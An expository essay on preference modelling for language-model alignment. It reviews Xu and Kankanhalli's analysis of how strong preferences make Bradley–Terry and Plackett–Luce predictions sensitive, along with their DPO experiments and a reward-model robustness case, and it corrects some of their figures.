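The score difference serves as the logit. A reward model is a network that computes this score for any prompt and response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives reward model sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly.

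*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a training method that needs no separate reward model. A response's score is a constant β times ln(π/π_ref), where π is the probability the language model assigns to the response and π_ref is the probability it assigned before DPO training.

### From two probabilities to a third

Suppose that people have compared i with k and k with j, but never i with j. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, ask how much the prediction for i and j depends on the other two probabilities. The inverse of the logistic function, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), turns each probability into a score difference. The differences add up, because s_i − s_j = (s_i − s_k) + (s_k − s_j), so

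p_ij = σ(logit(p_ik) + logit(p_kj))

The odds multiply, so if i beats k at odds of 99 to 1 and k beats j at odds of 1 to 49, then i beats j at odds of 99 to 49, or about 2 to 1.

The logistic function has slope p(1 − p) where its output is p, so its inverse has slope 1/(p(1 − p)), which is at least 4 and has no upper limit.

| Probability | Score difference | Slope of the inverse logistic function |
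|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 101 |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 10,001 |

A small change in p_ik passes first through this inverse function and then through the logistic function. The gain from p_ik to p_ij is the product of the two slopes:

∂p_ij/∂p_ik = p_ij(1 − p_ij) / (p_ik(1 − p_ik))

p_ij is highly sensitive to small changes in p_ik when p_ik is nearly certain and p_ij is close to even. In Xu and Kankanhalli's example, a dataset has p_ik = 0.99 and p_kj = 0.02. Two models learn p_kj exactly, but one overestimates p_ik by 1% and the other underestimates it by 1%.

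| p_ik | s_i − s_k | s_k − s_j | s_i − s_j | p_ij |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9801 | 3.90 | −3.89 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 (dataset) | 4.60 | −3.89 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | −3.89 | 5.32 | 0.995 |

A difference of 2 percentage points in p_ik becomes a difference of 49 points in p_ij. Xu and Kankanhalli give the higher p_ij as 0.96, and as 0.95 when they return to the example later, but their formula gives 0.995, which makes their point slightly stronger. A p_ik of 0.999 would give 0.95. The conference version (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) still has 0.96.

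The gain provably exceeds any bound as p_ik approaches 1 and p_kj approaches 0 together, so that the two score differences nearly cancel. This holds for the logistic function and for any other smooth, symmetric curve that rises steadily from 0 to 1, because every such curve flattens out at the ends and its inverse must be steep there. For the logistic function, the gain is about 2,500 when p_ik = 0.9999 and p_kj = 0.0001.

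A near-certain p_ik makes p_ij highly sensitive only if p_kj is also a strong preference in the opposite direction. If p_kj stays at 0.02, the gain can't exceed 49 however close p_ik comes to 1. If p_kj is 0.5, k and j have equal scores, so p_ij equals p_ik and the gain is exactly 1. If p_kj is 0.98, so that i clearly beats k and k clearly beats j, the gain at p_ik = 0.99 is only 0.02.

For any fixed p_kj, p_ij rises from 0 to 1 as p_ik rises from 0 to 1, so the gain averages 1 over the whole range. If the gain is above 1 near one end, it must therefore be below 1 elsewhere. At p_kj = 0.02, half of the rise in p_ij happens while p_ik goes from 0.98 to 1.

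### Rankings of three or more options

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of K options, building each ranking from the top. Softmax over all K scores gives the probability of each option coming first, softmax over the remaining K − 1 gives the probability of each coming second, and so on. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of the probabilities of the options chosen at each position.

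To compare the two models, Xu and Kankanhalli plot the two input probabilities as the sides of a unit square and measure the area in which the gain exceeds a number M. For Bradley–Terry, the area is 7.4% of the square at M = 2 and 0.32% at M = 10. For Plackett–Luce it is

β² / (6αM²)

Here α and β depend on the score differences (this β is not the constant in DPO). With three or more options, α is above 1 and β is below 1, so at M = 10 the area is less than 0.17%. Each additional option raises α and lowers β, so by this measure sensitivity shrinks as K grows. Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that longer rankings may make preference models more robust, though they cost more to collect.

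The two areas are only loosely comparable because the Bradley–Terry area is computed over probabilities of pairwise preferences, while the Plackett–Luce area is computed over probabilities of complete rankings. Setting K = 2 should turn the Plackett–Luce result into the Bradley–Terry one, but it gives 1/(6M²), which is only about half the Bradley–Terry area when M is large. The Plackett–Luce gain is also calculated as if one ranking's probability could change while the others in the formula stayed fixed. With three options, the formula contains all six possible rankings, whose probabilities must sum to one, so none can change alone.

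Under Plackett–Luce, the probability that i ranks above j is still σ(s_i − s_j), whatever the value of K, so the formula that links p_ij to p_ik and p_kj is unchanged, as is its sensitivity. Longer rankings could still help because someone who ranks i, j and k compares i with j directly, so we don't have to infer that preference from the other two.

### Dogs, cats and birds

Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether the effect appears in language models after training, since these are not themselves preference models. They built datasets of questions about whether the model would rather have, say, a dog or a cat. In each dataset, the first animal beat the second in 99% of their comparisons. The share of comparisons in which the second beat the third varied across the datasets from 0% to 100%, in steps of 5 points. No question compared the first with the third. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on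 each dataset with DPO, using three random seeds, then asked it about each pair 200 times and counted the answers.

The learned preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. A second model, Zephyr-7B, behaved similarly. When the first animal beat the second only half the time, the preferences changed roughly in proportion to the data, as the formula predicts for a p_12 of 0.5.

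The experiment's steps are too coarse to test the formula where p_13 is most sensitive to p_23. With p_12 at 0.99, the predicted p_13 jumps from 0 to 0.84 in the first step, as p_23 goes from 0 to 0.05. The gain exceeds 1 only while p_23 is below about 0.09, a range that includes only two of the 21 settings. Xu and Kankanhalli acknowledge that some of the large changes fell outside the sensitive region, and suggest existing biases in the models and difficulties in training as possible reasons.

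DPO could also have added some steepness, because its constant β, which was set to 0.1, acts like a low temperature. Fitting a preference of 0.6 exactly requires a score difference of 0.41, and therefore a difference of 4.1 in the logarithms of the probability ratios. A language model that started out indifferent would then give the preferred answer 98% of the time. The proportional results at p_12 = 0.5 suggest that training stopped well short of an exact fit, so this effect can't be the whole explanation.

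### One added sentence

Xu and Kankanhalli also applied two existing reward models to 8,552 pairs of responses from a public dataset. In 21% of the pairs, the larger one, a 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, assigned a probability of at least 0.99 to the response people had chosen. The smaller one, based on DeBERTa, did so in only 2%. The difference comes from how widely each model spreads its scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a variance above 1, preference probabilities cluster near 0 and 1 instead of around 0.5.

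In one constructed case, the larger model makes a mistake. A user asks about a poison that would make somebody ill. The cautious reply asks why the user wants to know, and a reworded version adds a sentence expressing reluctance to answer. The two harmful replies offer help, one at length and one briefly.

| Comparison | Probability, original cautious reply | Probability, reworded | Score difference, original | Score difference, reworded |
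|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the long harmful reply | 0.9993 | 0.9820 | 7.3 | 4.0 |
| Against the short harmful reply | 0.9526 | 0.4378 | 3.0 | −0.3 |

Xu and Kankanhalli attribute the large change in the second comparison to the small one in the first. The score differences, recalculated here from their probabilities, suggest another cause. The added sentence lowered the cautious reply's score by 3.3. That drop barely changes the preference probability against the long harmful reply, where the logistic curve is almost flat, but changes it a lot against the short one, where the curve is steep. The reward model scores each reply separately rather than computing one preference from the other two, and here it gave very different scores to two replies that mean nearly the same thing.

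This is a real fault in the reward model, which the near-certain probability hid but did not cause. The numerical example with 0.9801 and 0.9999 has the same weakness if the error comes from training, as Xu and Kankanhalli suppose. Training adjusts scores, and the difference between the scores for i and k is 5.3 larger in one model than in the other. That is more than the logit change that took the ten-feature logistic regression from 5% to 88%. On the scale of scores, the change is not amplified, because any change in s_i − s_k changes s_i − s_j by the same amount.

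### When the error really is in the probability

The argument applies directly when someone estimates a probability and then derives a score from it. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which people prefer one response 80% of the time, but the few available labels all favor it. With five labels, this happens about a third of the time. The estimated probability is then 1, and the score difference that fits it is infinite. DPO's penalty is meant to keep the language model close to its starting point, but the best solution here gives the losing response a probability of zero however strong the penalty is. Separate reward models are less affected because developers usually regularise them, which keeps the scores finite.

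Even here, the slope of the inverse function exaggerates the problem, because estimates of near-certain probabilities tend to have smaller errors. With n labels, the typical error in an estimated probability is √(p(1 − p)/n). Multiplying by the slope gives the typical error in the score difference:

1 / √(n p(1 − p))

For a fixed number of labels, the standard error of the estimated score difference is five times as large at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5, whereas the slope of the logit is 25 times as large. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) expresses the same relationship through the information one label gives about the score difference, which in the Bradley–Terry model is p(1 − p) and is greatest at p = 0.5. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) accordingly recommends collecting labels on varied pairs whose outcome is not too predictable.

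Training only weakly constrains the score differences of lopsided pairs, for a related reason. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* points out that the gradients vanish as a reward model becomes confident about a pair, so training does little to correct the remaining error in the score difference. If the loss on a pair that people decide 99 to 1 ends up 0.003 above its minimum, the score difference could be 3.90 instead of 4.60, an error of 0.70. For an evenly matched pair, the same extra loss allows an error of only 0.16. The 0.9801 in the example is therefore a plausible result of imperfect training. The 0.9999 is less plausible because its extra loss is about 12 times as large.

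Rounding can also introduce error into the probability. If a table reports p_ik as 0.99, the true value could be anywhere from 0.985 to 0.995. If p_kj is exactly 0.02, the inferred p_ij could range from 0.57 to 0.80. Storing the score differences avoids this.

How much this sensitivity matters depends on how lopsided the preferences are. Xu and Kankanhalli mention that it could also matter in Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two language models. Xing analysed 15,001 of its votes on 74 pairs of models, and the largest log odds were about 1.8, a probability of 0.86. At that level, a small change in one preference probability changes another by at most about twice as much. The votes also depart slightly from the Bradley–Terry assumption behind the formula, which requires the log odds around any loop of models to sum to zero. The part that breaks this rule made up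 4.2% of the total (measured by weighted squares), compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where only chance produced departures. Xu and Kankanhalli note that their results do not cover preferences that no single set of scores can represent.

They see a trade-off between representing strong preferences faithfully and keeping predictions stable, and suggest that weakening strong preferences may suit general-purpose models better. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues do this by changing the training objective. The usual objective, expressed in terms of preferences, maximises the logit of the preference probability, so raising a preference from 0.98 to 0.99 is worth as much as raising another from 0.50 to 0.67. Their alternative maximises the probability itself, so the first increase is worth 0.01 and the second 0.17. Because a probability can't exceed 1, unanimous labels no longer overwhelm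 the penalty.
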